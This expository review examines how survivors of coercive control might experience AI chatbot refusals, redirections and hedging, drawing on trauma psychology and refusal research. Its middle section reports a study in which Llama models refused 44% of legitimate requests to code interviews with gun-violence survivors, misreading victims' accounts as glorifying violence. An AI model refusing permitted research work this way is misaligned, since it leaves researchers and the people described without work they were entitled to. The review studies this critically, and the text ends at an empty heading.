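# How people with histories of coercive control perceive AI refusals and redirections

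## Coercive control and the ways an AI declines a request

Coercive control is a sustained pattern of isolation, monitoring, intimidation and rule-setting by which one person dominates another, with or without physical violence. A survivor is anyone, of any gender, who has lived or is living under such control; the term does not imply a diagnosis. When survivors ask AI chatbots questions, the chatbots sometimes refuse outright, give a partial answer, change the subject or enforce a limit without explaining it. Researchers have barely begun to study how survivors experience these responses, or whether some ways of declining leave them feeling less dismissed than others. No published study appears to compare survivors with other users, so any answer has to combine what psychologists know about coercive control with what researchers have learned about refusals by studying other groups.

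### What coercive control is

The term "coercive control" gets most of its current meaning from Evan Stark, an American sociologist and forensic social worker who co-founded an early shelter for battered women. Stark came to see the violence these women described as part of a wider strategy that also cut them off from friends, money, food and transport. The main means of control is "the micro-regulation of everyday behaviors" (quoted in Veteran Feminists of America, *Evan Stark Obit*, 2024), such as how a woman dresses, cooks, cleans, socialises or looks after her children. In *Coercive Control* (2007), Stark therefore treated this kind of abuse as a "liberty crime" more than a crime of assault.

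Stark's book *Coercive Control* defines coercion and control separately, and Stark and Hester (2019) restate the definitions in a review also titled *Coercive Control*. Coercion is "the use of force or threats to compel or dispel a particular response". Control refers to "structural forms of deprivation, exploitation, and command that compel obedience indirectly". A man who threatens to hit his partner if she goes out is coercing her. If he keeps her bank card so that she has to ask him for bus fare, he is controlling her and may never need to threaten her. Stark argued that coercion and control together produce a "condition of unfreedom" in which the person feels trapped.

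Section 76 of the *Serious Crime Act 2015* made repeated or continuous controlling or coercive behaviour a crime in England and Wales from December 2015. The two people must be "personally connected", which covers spouses, partners, former partners, relatives and people who share parental responsibility for a child. The behaviour must have a "serious effect" on the victim, meaning that the victim either fears violence on at least two occasions or suffers serious alarm or distress with a substantial adverse effect on day-to-day life. The offence also requires that the perpetrator knows or ought to know that the behaviour will have this effect. The maximum sentence is five years. The accused has a defence if they believed they were acting in the other person's best interests and their behaviour was reasonable in all the circumstances, unless the victim feared violence.

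The statute is narrower than the everyday idea in some ways. It excludes employers, religious leaders and anyone else without a family or intimate tie, and it requires proof of harm. Under Scotland's 2018 law on domestic abuse, the test is instead whether a reasonable person would expect the behaviour to cause harm.

### What it is not

Coercive control is a pattern of behaviour rather than a single event such as an assault, and police have found that difference hard to work with. Stark and Hester report that, because officers in Northumberland treated each complaint as new, a man was no more likely to face a criminal sanction after his fiftieth offence than after his first. Under the government's statutory guidance, *Controlling or coercive behaviour* (2023), officers should now look beyond the immediate incident to the conduct surrounding it.

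Coercive control can be almost invisible to other people. Olivia, one of thirteen women in County Durham whom Caltekin interviewed for *He Knew the System* (2026), had a partner who dropped numbers into the conversation when they were out with friends. He counted up from one, and if he reached ten, he was going to assault her that night. Their friends heard only small talk. When Olivia thought about telling the police, she realised he would say he had only been having a conversation.

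*The Trauma and Mental Health Impacts of Coercive Control* (Lohmann, Cowlishaw and colleagues, 2023) uses the sociologist Michael Johnson's distinction between ordinary conflict, in which arguments flare up, often on both sides, and an enduring pattern of domination. The same threat can occur in either, and telling which requires looking at the surrounding months or years. Emotional abuse can also occur without domination, as when a partner insults and belittles someone but doesn't run their life. Questionnaires try to separate the two, with one set of items for verbal abuse and another for dominance and isolation, but Lohmann and colleagues think some overlap is likely.

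Control can also do damage without violence. Stark and Hester estimate that perhaps a third of cases involve no notable violent incidents. They cite a national sample in Finland in which older women, whose partners had not assaulted them for ten years on average, reported more fear and depression than younger women whose partners were still assaulting them. They also describe a study of 965 separated couples in Arizona. Among the women who reported forced sex, escalating violence or threats to their lives after the separation, 80% had experienced moderate to high coercive control during the marriage but little or no physical violence.

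Researchers disagree about how far the concept of coercive control applies beyond men's abuse of women. Stark tied it closely to inequality between the sexes and doubted that enough was known to describe it in same-sex couples. Hester and Catherine Donovan surveyed 746 LGBT people in the UK and found that coercive control occurs in same-sex relationships and that people experienced it in similar ways.

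### Five tactics

Isolation tends to start early and get worse over time. Bella, another of Caltekin's interviewees, lived under coercive control for twenty years. She described her world as a massive box that got smaller as she lost contact with her family and then her friends. Her husband let her garden and keep chickens and dogs, but she said "there was a price for it".

Surveillance may not require technology. In a case study in *Controlling or coercive behaviour*, a man asks his partner's young son to spy on her to find out where she goes and whom she talks to while he works night shifts. Phones make surveillance easier. National Elf Service's *The entrapment caused by coercive control may be central to its impacts* (2024) summarises interviews with 16 women in which monitoring and device tracking came up.

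Some controlling partners set rules and then change them. Anna told Caltekin that she was apologising about twenty times a day, possibly more, because the rules would change "and I wouldn't know that he changed them". She could not keep herself safe by obeying, because she never knew what she had done wrong.

An abuser may punish a victim for telling an outsider. After Bella left her partner and a court granted her a protective order, he brought four civil claims against her, alleging that she had taken a hammer to his walls and stolen his money. She spent months defending herself, and the police told her they could do nothing.

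The last tactic is denying what the victim has seen and felt, which is called gaslighting when it is sustained. One woman told the police inspectorate that a man had been smashing things and hitting her on the night officers came to her house. They found her trembling and not making much sense, while he was calm and well-educated and told them "he'd never laid a hand on me".

### How common it is, and what it does to health

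Nobody has a good count of coercive control by itself. The nearest current figure for England and Wales is for domestic abuse. According to *Domestic abuse in England and Wales overview* (2026), from the Office for National Statistics (ONS), 9.6% of people aged 16 and over, about 4.7 million, experienced domestic abuse in the year to March 2026 (11.5% of women and 7.6% of men). About a quarter (24.6%) had experienced it at some point since turning 16. The annual figure was 7.8% a year earlier. The ONS thinks the rise is partly real, though changes to the questionnaire may have affected its size.

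These numbers cover every form of domestic abuse, including single incidents. ONS (2025) explained that the survey's questions do not match the section 76 offence closely enough to produce an estimate for it. Police recorded 49,557 such offences in the year to March 2025, up from 4,246 in the year to March 2017, but this count rises as officers learn to recognise the crime, and it excludes victims who never contact the police. Lohmann and colleagues cite research that found coercive control in up to 58% of abusive relationships. Multiplying that by the survey figure would be unwise because the definitions differ.

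The evidence on mental health is better. Lohmann and colleagues found 68 studies that measured coercive control alongside psychological symptoms and pooled the results of 45. The average correlation was .32 (95% confidence interval .28 to .37) with symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and .27 (.22 to .31) with depression. These are moderate associations by convention. They were about the same size as those for psychological abuse in general (.34 for PTSD and .33 for depression). The reviewers had expected coercive control to have stronger associations, and they suspect that questionnaires that count behaviours measure entrapment poorly.

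Correlations with PTSD in individual studies varied widely, from slightly below zero to .56, and were stronger among people in shelters and support services (.40) than in the community (.26). All the pooled data were cross-sectional, so they cannot establish that coercive control caused the symptoms. Fewer than one in twenty of the pooled studies used a diagnostic instrument; the rest measured symptom severity. Three quarters of the reviewed studies recruited only women.

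A correlation of .32 also means that exposure to coercive control accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in PTSD symptoms between people. Many survivors have no disorder. Some knew at the time what was happening to them, but others, like Jennifer in Caltekin's study, did not notice how much they had changed until well afterwards. The police guidance warns officers that there are no "typical" victims, and this also applies to anyone who designs a chatbot with survivors in mind.

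### How an AI declines

A refusal is a response in which an AI system does not do what the user asked, whether or not it says so. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to check whether another person can see their phone's location. The request is harmless, and a full answer would explain which settings to open and where the phone lists the people who have access. The table shows eight ways a chatbot could withhold that answer. The replies are invented examples.

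| Way of declining | What the system does | Reply to the question about the phone |
|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | Declines and gives no reason | "I can't help with that." |
| Explained refusal | Declines and states why | "I can't help with that. People can use details about location tracking to follow someone in secret, so I don't provide them." |
| Moralising refusal | Presents the request, or the person making it, as wrong | "Ask yourself why you want to hide from someone who cares about you." |
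| Partial compliance | Gives general information, withholds specifics and does not announce that it has done so | "Phones can share their location in several ways. It's a good idea to review your privacy settings regularly." |
| Hedging | Qualifies the answer so heavily that the user cannot tell what the system holds or will do | "It may be possible in some cases for others to see a location, though this depends on many factors and might not apply to you." |
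| Redirection | Steers the user to another topic, another kind of help or another source of help | "Location sharing is often about trust. Shall we work on how to raise it with them?" |
| Referral | Redirects the user to a hotline, a professional or a public service | "A domestic abuse helpline can talk this through with you." |
| Conversation ended by the system | Closes the chat, so that the user cannot reply | A notice that the conversation is over, above a text box that no longer works |

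Real replies mix these types. A bare refusal often comes with a helpline number, and an explanation can become a lecture within a sentence. A reply that fits one of the rows also isn't always a refusal, since a system can answer the question in full and then add a helpline. The rows differ, too, in how easily the reader can tell that something was withheld. Someone who reads "I can't help with that" at least knows to look elsewhere, whereas someone who gets the vague advice about privacy settings may think that is all there is to know.

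Developers train models to decline requests mainly so that the models don't help people do harm. *Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) describes chatbots giving users detailed, personal guidance on stalking and harassment, and one of its criticisms is that the systems fail to refuse such requests. But a question about phone tracking can come from a stalker or from someone trying to escape one, and the model may have only a line of text to tell them apart.

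### Four kinds of evidence

There is little research on abuse and chatbots. McGlynn and colleagues reviewed more than 2,300 studies and found 12 that dealt with chatbots and violence against women and girls. Half of those looked at one product, the companion app Replika, and nine used data from 2023 or earlier.

Some newer research examines what models produce without asking survivors about it. In *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection*, Prama, Fudolig and colleagues (2026) rewrote 475 posts from a relationship-advice forum to cover every combination of male and female victim and perpetrator, then had four AI models judge whether each version described partner violence. Meta's Llama 4 labeled 40% of the posts as partner violence when both people were women and 31% when a woman was abusing a man. A man asking for help has reason to care about that gap, but the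 labels don't show how he would feel on reading a model's reply.

Evidence about how people feel when an AI declines a request comes from four sources, including trauma psychology and experiments on refusal styles. Trauma psychology shows how people who have lived under domination respond to threat, uncertainty and disbelief from other people, so it can only support predictions about how they respond to chatbots. In experiments on refusal styles, researchers show different wordings to members of the general public, usually at random, which lets them conclude that the wording caused any difference in ratings. The difference could be larger, smaller or absent among survivors of coercive control. Statisticians call this moderation, meaning that the size of an effect depends on who the person is, and researchers can test for it only if they recorded participants' histories.

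Interviews with people who turn to chatbots for support cover real-life refusals, which came at a bad moment and over something that mattered to them. They can reveal reactions that no experimenter thought to ask about. They cannot show how common a reaction is, and an interviewee who has lived under coercive control may never mention that history.

Studies of survivors and support chatbots come closest to addressing this question. Some of these chatbots, such as Ruth, are made for people in abusive relationships. Prama and colleagues report that the US National Domestic Violence Hotline now recommends Ruth. These studies can show what survivors want from a chatbot and what puts them off. But without a comparison group, researchers cannot tell whether a reaction comes from a history of coercive control or is the annoyance anyone might feel at being turned away.

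## Why a refusal might be experienced as control

Survivors of coercive control might react more strongly than other people when a chatbot turns them away, because the refusal could remind them of how their abuser treated them. In *The Silencing Engine*, Bryan Carter (2026), a technology executive and writer, argues that this happens and that AI safety measures repeat the pattern of coercive control. The essay is personal and contains no interviews, survey or experiment, but it describes in some detail what about a refusal might hurt, so its argument can be compared with research.

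### Two claims in one essay

Carter imagines a user who has no therapist and wants to put an experience of abuse into words for a listener that won't judge them or call the police. The system flags the description as harmful, then hedges, offers a hotline number, or closes the conversation with a notice about the terms of service. Carter argues that the software mistakes a report of harm for the harm itself, and that it can't tell someone planning violence from someone describing it, or a present crisis from one that ended twenty years ago.

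Abusers also punish victims for telling others about the abuse. Carter writes that children in violent homes learn what not to say at the emergency room, and that the habit can last a lifetime. The essay's example is Emma Gatewood, who lived with a violent husband for thirty years and later hiked the Appalachian Trail. She told reporters she was a widow while her husband was still alive. If Carter is right, a user whose account of abuse gets flagged learns again not to talk about it.

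Carter's other claim is about how AI systems describe themselves. If a user asks a chatbot for its favourite colour, it may reply that as an AI it doesn't have one. Carter thinks replies like this sound like what abused people learn to say, such as "I can't have opinions" and "my feelings don't count". Carter argues that survivors recognise the script involuntarily, and that it can upset them even if they don't believe the AI is conscious.

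In one of these claims, a system that flags a user's account of abuse resembles the abuser. In the other, a chatbot that declines to have opinions resembles the victim, and the user is a witness. Either claim could be true without the other, and they would need different remedies. A better filter might solve the problem of flagged accounts, but to stop sounding silenced, a chatbot would have to talk more freely about its supposed inner life. Developers discourage this so that users don't mistake the chatbot for a person, which Carter accepts is a reasonable aim.

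The claim about the silenced machine looks weaker. A silenced person has something to say but doesn't dare say it, whereas a chatbot that says it has no favourite colour is reporting, rightly or wrongly, that it has no preference to express. Carter treats "I don't" and "I'm not allowed to" as the same kind of statement, but only "I'm not allowed to" sounds like someone under orders. A survivor who spent years managing a partner's moods might instead find it restful to talk to something that claims to have none. No study seems to have tested either reaction.

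The claim about flagged accounts deserves a closer look. It needs four things to be true:

- Refusals share features with controlling behaviour.
- Survivors notice the likeness.
- Noticing it causes distress.
- The distress arises even when the user knows that the AI has no intentions towards them.

### What refusals share with controlling behaviour

Refusals share some features with coercive control. The system sets the rule and the user can't negotiate. Users often discover a rule by breaking it, as Anna did in County Durham when her partner changed the rules without telling her. If the system ends the conversation, the penalty follows directly from what the user said. A system that also denied withholding anything would come close to gaslighting.

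*Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (2026) treats the moderation of online content as a form of punishment. It combines auto-ethnography, in which researchers study their own experiences, with procedural justice, the study of what makes people see a decision process as fair. People generally want a say, an explanation and consistent rules, and a refusal can lack all three. This kind of research can show that a thoughtful person experiences moderation as punishment, but not how many people do.

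A refusal resembles particular moments in an abusive relationship, such as a partner's order to drop the subject, much more than it resembles the relationship as a whole. A chatbot that declines a question withholds one answer, which does not amount to a pattern of control.

In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026) ran into the problem of AI systems treating accounts of violence as an offence while studying whether AI models could take over the slow work of sorting interviews into themes. They used 21 interviews, each about an hour long, with Black men who had survived firearm violence. An anthropologist had recorded them between 2013 and 2015, after a trauma centre in the Washington, DC area admitted the men with violent injuries.

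The team used two of Meta's models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In most runs they cut the transcripts into passages of about a paragraph and asked the model to list the themes in each one. A typical prompt told the model that it was an anthropologist trying to understand the experiences of gun violence survivors. The team did this 118 times, varying the prompt and how they divided the text.

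The models refused 44% of the requests on average. For some of the men, refusals excluded up to 65% of what they had said. The most common reason the models gave was that the descriptions of violence were too graphic. In some replies, they declined to "discuss content that promotes or glorifies violence", although the speakers were the ones who had been injured. In others, they declined to sexualise or objectify the survivors, which nobody had asked them to do. The content did not prevent three human coders from working on the same interviews for about twelve hours each.

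This is good evidence that, as Carter describes, a model can respond to a victim's account as though it were an endorsement of violence. But the men never talked to the models, so the study can't show how a refusal would have felt to them. The refusal rate also varied widely between runs (standard deviation 25 percentage points), so the prompt's wording and the amount of context probably matter.

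The 44% figure also doesn't show how often a current chatbot would turn away someone describing a controlling partner. The models date from 2024 and have about one billion and eight billion parameters, so they are much older and smaller than the chatbots most people use now. Zhu and colleagues note that Llama has a reputation for being cautious with controversial prompts. Many accounts of coercive control also contain nothing graphic, so a filter that is triggered by bullet wounds may not be triggered by a story about a confiscated bank card.

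### Whether survivors would notice the likeness

Carter thinks survivors recognise the pattern instantly. Trauma research, mostly on PTSD, gives this some support. People with PTSD tend to be on guard for danger, which psychologists call hypervigilance, and to read threat into situations that could be harmless. *Adaptation of an Emotional Stroop Test for Screening of PTSD* describes victims of partner violence as living in prolonged vigilance. They react strongly to neutral things and may continue to do so after leaving the relationship.

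*Threat-Related Interpretation Biases and Intolerance of Uncertainty in Individuals Exposed to Trauma* (Arditte Hall and Arditte, 2024) surveyed 342 adults online who had lived through trauma, 156 of whom screened positive for PTSD on a questionnaire. The study measured how threatening participants found ambiguous sentences and how quickly they resolved the ambiguity. On both measures, people with more severe PTSD symptoms tended to see more threat in the sentences.

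A bare refusal is also an ambiguous sentence. "I can't help with that" could mean that the request was dangerous, that the user is under suspicion, or that the system can't do the task. Someone who tends to interpret ambiguity as threatening might well take it as an accusation. This is a prediction from the findings, since none of the participants read a chatbot's reply.

Researchers have also studied how strongly reminders of trauma catch people's attention, using the emotional Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word while ignoring its meaning. *Characterizing emotional Stroop interference in posttraumatic stress disorder*, a meta-analysis of 47 studies, found that words related to trauma slow down people with PTSD more than healthy people. People with depression or anxiety disorders slow down in the same way on words related to their own condition, so the effect isn't specific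 to trauma. A refusal that happened to use an abuser's favourite phrase might therefore catch a survivor's attention, but slower colour naming doesn't show that the survivor would think the chatbot was behaving like their abuser.

In *Violence Exposure Is Associated With Atypical Appraisal of Threat Among Women* (Perizzolo Pointet, Moser and colleagues, 2021), 30 women in Geneva, 16 of whom had a history of PTSD from interpersonal violence, rated the dominance of computer-generated male faces. Women with more exposure to violence rated the faces as less dominant, the opposite of what would be expected if violence made people quicker to spot domination. Among the 27 women with complete data, those with more hyperarousal, the group of symptoms that includes being on guard, gave lower ratings to the most dominant faces (r = −.49). The team calculated at least fifty correlations, including this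 one. The correlation with overall PTSD severity was smaller and not statistically significant (r = −.28).

Silvestri, Gobbo and colleagues (2025), in *The Perception of Trustworthiness and Emotional Identification in Women*, got a different result with photographs of real people. They compared 24 women living in shelters after partner violence with 24 women who reported no history of violence. Overall, the groups did not differ in how trustworthy they found the faces. In a follow-up analysis, the women in shelters rated trustworthy-looking men lower than the other women did (3.5 against 4.2 on a seven-point scale). This is weak evidence, because the broader test for this kind of group difference was not significant (p = .18).

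Silvestri and colleagues suggest that timing may explain the contradiction. A woman who is still with an abusive man may need to see him as trustworthy in order to cope, whereas a woman who has left and had some help may have learned to distrust men in general. They also point out that people may judge computer-generated faces differently from real ones. If the timing explanation is right, people still living under coercive control might be less likely than others to see a refusal as controlling, and people who have left might be more likely to.

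Most of this research is about PTSD or violence, and it takes an extra step to get from there to coercive control. Lohmann and colleagues supply part of that step with their pooled correlation of .32 between coercive control and PTSD symptoms. It's tempting to reason that coercive control goes with PTSD, that PTSD goes with seeing threat, and that coercive control must therefore go with seeing threat. Correlations don't chain together like this. If A and B correlate at r₁, and B and C correlate at r₂, then the correlation between A and C can lie anywhere in the range

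r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)).

If PTSD symptoms correlated at .5 (an invented figure) with reading threat into ambiguous sentences, the correlation between coercive control and reading threat could still be anything from −.66 to .98, so researchers would have to measure it directly.

Another gap in the research is complex PTSD, a diagnosis that adds difficulties with emotions, self-image and relationships to the usual symptoms of PTSD. People are most likely to develop it after prolonged trauma that they can't easily escape, so it may describe the effects of coercive control better than ordinary PTSD does. Lohmann and colleagues found just one study that measured both coercive control and complex PTSD.

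There is also a theoretical reason for doubt. Smith and Freyd (2013), in *Dangerous Safe Havens*, describe "betrayal blindness", in which a person stays unaware of mistreatment by someone they depend on because noticing it would put the relationship at risk. This fits survivors like Jennifer in County Durham, who didn't see how much she had changed until well afterwards. If something similar happens with chatbots, the people who rely on a chatbot most, for whom Carter's argument seems most compelling, would be the least likely to see its refusals as mistreatment.

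### Whether it would cause distress

A refusal could also hurt a survivor who never compares the chatbot with an abuser. People who tell someone about abuse sometimes get a bad response, and psychologists have studied what correlates with such responses. Many use Sarah Ullman's Social Reactions Questionnaire (2000), which asks people how others reacted to their disclosure.

*Social reactions to disclosure and perceived social support* used this questionnaire with women who had been sexually assaulted within the previous six months and had told someone. They reported positive reactions more often than negative ones, and the most common was reassurance that it wasn't their fault. The questionnaire divides negative reactions into "unsupportive acknowledgement" and the more hostile "turning against". In the first, the listener accepts the account but responds unhelpfully, for instance by trying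 to take control, getting excessively angry or telling the woman to go on with her life. About a third of the women said that people had treated them differently, in a negative way, after they spoke up.

A chatbot's instruction to call a hotline may come across as an attempt to take over. A change of subject resembles advice to move on, and a moralising refusal resembles blame.

Negative reactions to disclosure are fairly consistently associated with worse mental health. Tirone, Orlowska and colleagues (2021), in *The association between social support and posttraumatic stress symptoms among survivors*, pooled 29 studies of 6,510 adults, most of them women. The studies covered physical or sexual abuse by a partner or caregiver, and sexual assaults where the researchers hadn't recorded who committed them. Negative reactions correlated at .35 with PTSD symptoms (95% confidence interval .28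 to .42), while the correlation for positive reactions was close to zero (.04, −.07 to .15).

The same meta-analysis found that general support, such as having people to rely on, was associated with fewer symptoms (−.28). Support of all kinds had a stronger association with PTSD symptoms when the abuser was a romantic partner (−.31) than when a study mixed different types of perpetrator (−.10). This slightly strengthens the case for applying the findings to coercive control, although Tirone and colleagues urge caution because nearly half of the samples lacked information about the perpetrator.

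Woerner, Wyatt and Sullivan (2019) studied a group closer to people with histories of coercive control. *An Attempt to Conceptualize the Phenomenon of Stigma*, a review, reports that they gave Ullman's questionnaire to 173 people who had experienced partner violence. Of the three groups they found, the one that had received mostly negative reactions had the most depression and PTSD. The group that had received mostly positive reactions was no better off than the group that had received little reaction of either kind.

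If these patterns carried over to chatbots, avoiding a bad response would matter more than producing a warm one, and a plain refusal would be less worrying than one that lectures. The evidence is mixed even for human listeners. *What Survivors of Sexual Violence Want When Disclosing Their Experiences* notes that some studies found fewer PTSD symptoms among people who got positive reactions, while others found that these reactions had no effect on distress.

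The correlation of .35 does not prove that bad reactions cause PTSD, because every study in the meta-analysis measured reactions and symptoms at the same time. Someone with severe symptoms may remember other people's reactions as worse than they were, or may get worse reactions because friends find them hard to be around. The correlation also accounts for only about 12% of the variation in symptoms. The studies included only people who had experienced physical or sexual abuse, so they would have missed people who lived under coercive control without either.

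Two differences make these results even harder to apply to AI. The listeners in this research were mostly people who mattered to the speaker, and a friend who changes the subject reveals something about the friendship. The research also measured PTSD symptoms, which are long-lasting, whereas a user who reads an unwelcome reply may feel dismissed only briefly. Interviews with chatbot users are a better guide to that experience.

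In some ways a chatbot is more like an institution than a friend. A company writes its rules, and the user never meets the people responsible. *Institutional Betrayal and Institutional Courage* uses "institutional betrayal", a term Freyd coined, for "wrongdoings perpetrated by an institution upon individuals dependent on that institution", including a failure to respond supportively. According to *The Insidiousness of Institutional Betrayal*, a systematic review of research on campus sexual violence, the concept covers omissions and concerns the long-term effects of violated trust more than fear. Few people are afraid of what a chatbot will do to them, so the concept fits refusals quite well.

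Smith and Freyd tested the idea with 345 women at an American university, 233 of whom reported at least one unwanted sexual experience. They asked the women whether an institution had played a part in any of seven ways, such as making the experience seem like no big deal or covering it up. Of the 233 women, 46% said yes to at least one. The institution was most often the university. The researchers then examined whether unwanted sexual experiences were more closely associated with symptoms among women who also reported more institutional betrayal.

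They concluded that this was so for four of the six types of symptom they measured: anxiety, dissociation, sexual problems and symptoms specific to sexual trauma. In their table of results, the effect is statistically significant for only anxiety and the symptoms specific to sexual trauma. Institutional betrayal didn't predict any type of symptom by itself. The paper's summary gives R² values of .10 to .17 for the four types, but these measure how much of the variation the whole model explains, including the unwanted experiences, so attributing all of it to the institution would overestimate the effect.

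The seven items also differ in how much they resemble a refusal. Only nine women said that an institution had responded inadequately, five that it had punished them, and 21 that it had made the experience difficult to report. The most common complaints were that an institution had made such experiences seem like no big deal (50 women) or more likely to happen (39). A chatbot that declines to discuss an assault has not helped create the conditions for it. So the study gives little information about the kind of betrayal most relevant to refusals.

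Institutional betrayal also requires dependence. A student, for example, may depend on a university for housing and a degree. *Institutional courage buffers against institutional betrayal*, a paper on workplace sexual harassment, uses the concept partly because employees depend on their employer. Most people depend on a chatbot far less than this.

A survivor who gets one refusal from a chatbot, or reads about someone else's, might decide not to raise the subject with a chatbot again. *Development, Reliability, and Initial Validation of the Fear of Institutional Betrayal Questionnaire* suggests that fear of a poor response can itself deter people from seeking help, and that students may acquire this fear by hearing about others' bad experiences. To test whether refusals have this effect, researchers would need to track what users do after one.

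### How far the comparison with an abuser fails

Unlike an abuser, who wants to dominate a particular person, a chatbot has no plan to run the user's life, and the people who trained it don't know that the user exists. Carter replies that none of this changes how the experience feels. Research on well-meaning people offers some support for that. A meta-analysis of 51 studies by Emily Dworkin, Ullman and another colleague found that trying to distract survivors of sexual assault and other violence, or to control their decisions, seemed to be among the most harmful reactions. According to the University of Washington's *Avoid these phrases when trying to help an assault survivor*, the researchers were surprised that these reactions might do even more damage than blame, because the people who react this way usually mean well. Dworkin added that the research can't prove cause and effect.

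So good intentions may not prevent harm. But a well-meaning friend's opinion matters to the survivor, and a reply with no opinion behind it might not hurt as much. In the Stroop experiments, trauma-related words slow down participants with PTSD even though they know that a word on a screen can't harm them. It's therefore plausible that knowing how a chatbot works won't entirely prevent a reaction, though it might soften it. A survivor who thinks "that was the filter" can explain the refusal without believing they did anything wrong.

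A chatbot is also much easier to leave than an abusive partner, because a user can close it in a second and open another. Leaving an abuser can take years and can be dangerous, and even then he may keep using the courts against his former partner, as Bella's husband did. For most users, this difference is probably enough to keep a refusal from feeling like control.

Being free to leave a chatbot helps less when a user has no one else to confide in. Tirone and colleagues note that women in abusive relationships tend to have few people to turn to, which researchers generally attribute to abusers isolating them and victims keeping the abuse secret. In *Disclosure of Sexual and Physical Violence*, Seifert, Strøm and colleagues (2026) studied disclosure through a telephone survey of Norwegian adults, including 337 with a history of forcible rape and 1,626 who had experienced severe physical violence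 as adults. They point out that many people who have experienced violence wait a long time before telling anyone or never tell at all. Someone in this position who tries a chatbot first and is turned away may have no one else to tell.

Leaving doesn't necessarily undo the experience, either. In Smith and Freyd's university study, women who no longer belonged to the institution reported about as many forms of betrayal (1.08 on average) as women who still did (0.98). These figures count what happened, so they can't show whether the hurt had faded. In one kind of refusal, the user doesn't choose to leave, because the system ends the conversation when the user may want to stay and explain.

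The stakes of a refusal are also usually low, with no threat like the assault Olivia had to fear when her partner counted to ten. If survivors react to a refusal because they have learned to expect punishment, the reaction should weaken as they meet more refusals and nothing bad happens. Perizzolo Pointet and colleagues suggest that high stress may affect how widely a learned fear spreads to other situations and how persistent it is, so the reaction could take longer to weaken for some people.

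A refusal can do harm by withholding something useful. For example, a person who wants to know whether a partner can see their phone's location may need the answer before leaving the house. But that refusal would harm anyone in the same danger. If the argument about control is right, survivors would also feel worse when the chatbot refuses to help with something trivial.

Chatbot users see only their own conversations, so they can't tell whether a refusal follows a general rule or reflects a judgement about them. A survivor may take it personally because a controlling partner invents rules for one person and exempts himself, and part of the injury is being singled out. A chatbot's rules apply to everyone, and learning that every user gets the same refusal might make it feel less personal.

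The same rules can also affect some people more than others. In the firearm-violence interviews, African American English made refusals more likely, and one racial slur almost guaranteed a refusal even though the speakers weren't using it as an insult. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models' safeguards are biased against both the dialect and the experiences of these survivors. Their data can't show how much worse the men fared than other speakers, because everyone in the sample was a Black man with a violent injury. A filter on descriptions of violence applies to everyone, but people who have lived through violence will run into it more often, whatever their dialect, than people who have none to describe.

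### Predictable limits may reassure some survivors

All of this assumes that limits remind survivors of control, but some survivors might find clear limits reassuring. Anna's problem was partly that she could never learn the rules. If a chatbot declined the same request in the same way every time, politely and with a reason, she could learn where the limit was, and nothing would happen to her if she crossed it.

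Arditte Hall and Arditte's study of ambiguous sentences offers indirect support. They also measured intolerance of uncertainty, the tendency to find uncertainty threatening, which includes both a need to know what is coming and a tendency to freeze when one doesn't know. Participants who scored higher on either part saw more threat in the sentences. For people like this, a vague or inconsistent refusal might be worse than a firm and clear one. The study can't confirm this, because it didn't vary predictability and its participants had been through many kinds of trauma.

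The two hypotheses make different predictions. If refusals in general remind survivors of control, survivors should react worse than other people to all refusals, including clear and consistent ones. If the problem is unpredictability, that gap should be widest when the rule is vague or keeps changing, and it should shrink or even reverse when the rule is stable. Both hypotheses could be right about different people. Someone still living with an abuser might value a fixed rule because the rest of life at home is so unpredictable. Someone who left years ago might have resolved never to obey an unexplained rule again.

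A predictable refusal can probably still feel controlling, since a controlling partner can be perfectly consistent. A man who demands his partner's receipts every Friday has made a predictable rule, but it is controlling because it governs what his partner does. "I don't give medical dosages" limits the speaker's own conduct, while "you shouldn't be asking about that" limits the listener's. A survivor may have good reason to hear those two sentences differently, even if the chatbot gives no answer in either case.

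## Felt invalidation and what users report after a refusal

A user who reads "you shouldn't be asking about that" could feel annoyed, bossed about, dismissed or frightened. These reactions have different causes, and a chatbot that avoids causing one may still cause another. Felt invalidation is a person's sense that someone has dismissed, doubted or disapproved of their experience, feelings or judgement. Controlling partners often cause it by denying what the victim saw and felt, so it's the reaction to look for first in users' accounts of refusals.

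### What felt invalidation is

The idea comes from Marsha Linehan, the psychologist who developed dialectical behaviour therapy, originally for highly suicidal people with borderline personality disorder. She proposed that the disorder develops when someone with unusually strong emotions spends years in an "invalidating environment". In The Hospitalist's *Balanced therapy*, Linehan and Anthony DuBose describe three patterns in such an environment. Other people reject what the person says about their own experience. They punish or ignore ordinary sadness and fear, but pay attention to outbursts. They also make problems sound easier to solve than they are.

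One of their examples is Mary, an eight-year-old who says that other children teased her and hurt her feelings. Her mother tells her she is making too much of it. Mary begins to doubt her own reaction and looks to other people for clues about how to respond next time.

A chatbot could produce all three patterns. It could tell a woman that she may be misreading her husband, warn her about her language when she gets angry, or suggest she simply ask him for her bank card back.

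*The who and what of validation* (Kuo, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2022) summarises Linehan's definitions. Validation communicates that a person's responses make sense in their situation, and invalidation communicates that they are wrong about their own experience. By this definition, a refusal doesn't have to be invalidating, because "I can't help with that" isn't a claim about the user's experience. But the definition concerns what a speaker communicates, while felt invalidation concerns what the other person takes from it, so a survivor might still read the refusal as "I don't believe you".

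Linehan's theory is mostly about childhood, though *Family Connections in different settings and intensities* notes that romantic relationships can be invalidating environments too. Gaslighting fits that description well, but a single refusal doesn't, because DuBose and Linehan say that invalidation happens in every environment, even a loving one, and does harm when a vulnerable person experiences it constantly.

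The theory also predicts that people who struggle to manage their emotions will react more strongly to invalidation. Kuo and colleagues tested this with 126 students in Toronto. Each student listened to recordings and imagined a painful rejection, such as a mother's disappointment at their exam marks, then rated their emotions. A computer picked out the strongest emotion and told them that either 90% or only 10% of other people had felt the same. Students who struggled to manage their emotions reacted no differently from the others to the 10% message in their self-ratings, heart rate or sweating.

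This result is some evidence against the idea that vulnerable people always react more strongly to an automated message. The evidence is weak because a statistic shown on a screen for ten seconds is a very mild form of invalidation, and difficulty with emotions is not the same as a history of coercive control. Two earlier experiments that Kuo and colleagues review did find that invalidating feedback raised people's heart rates, and in one of them validating feedback was no better than neutral feedback. Similarly, in research on disclosures of abuse, bad reactions from others go with worse symptoms, but good ones make little difference.

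### Three reactions that are easy to confuse with it

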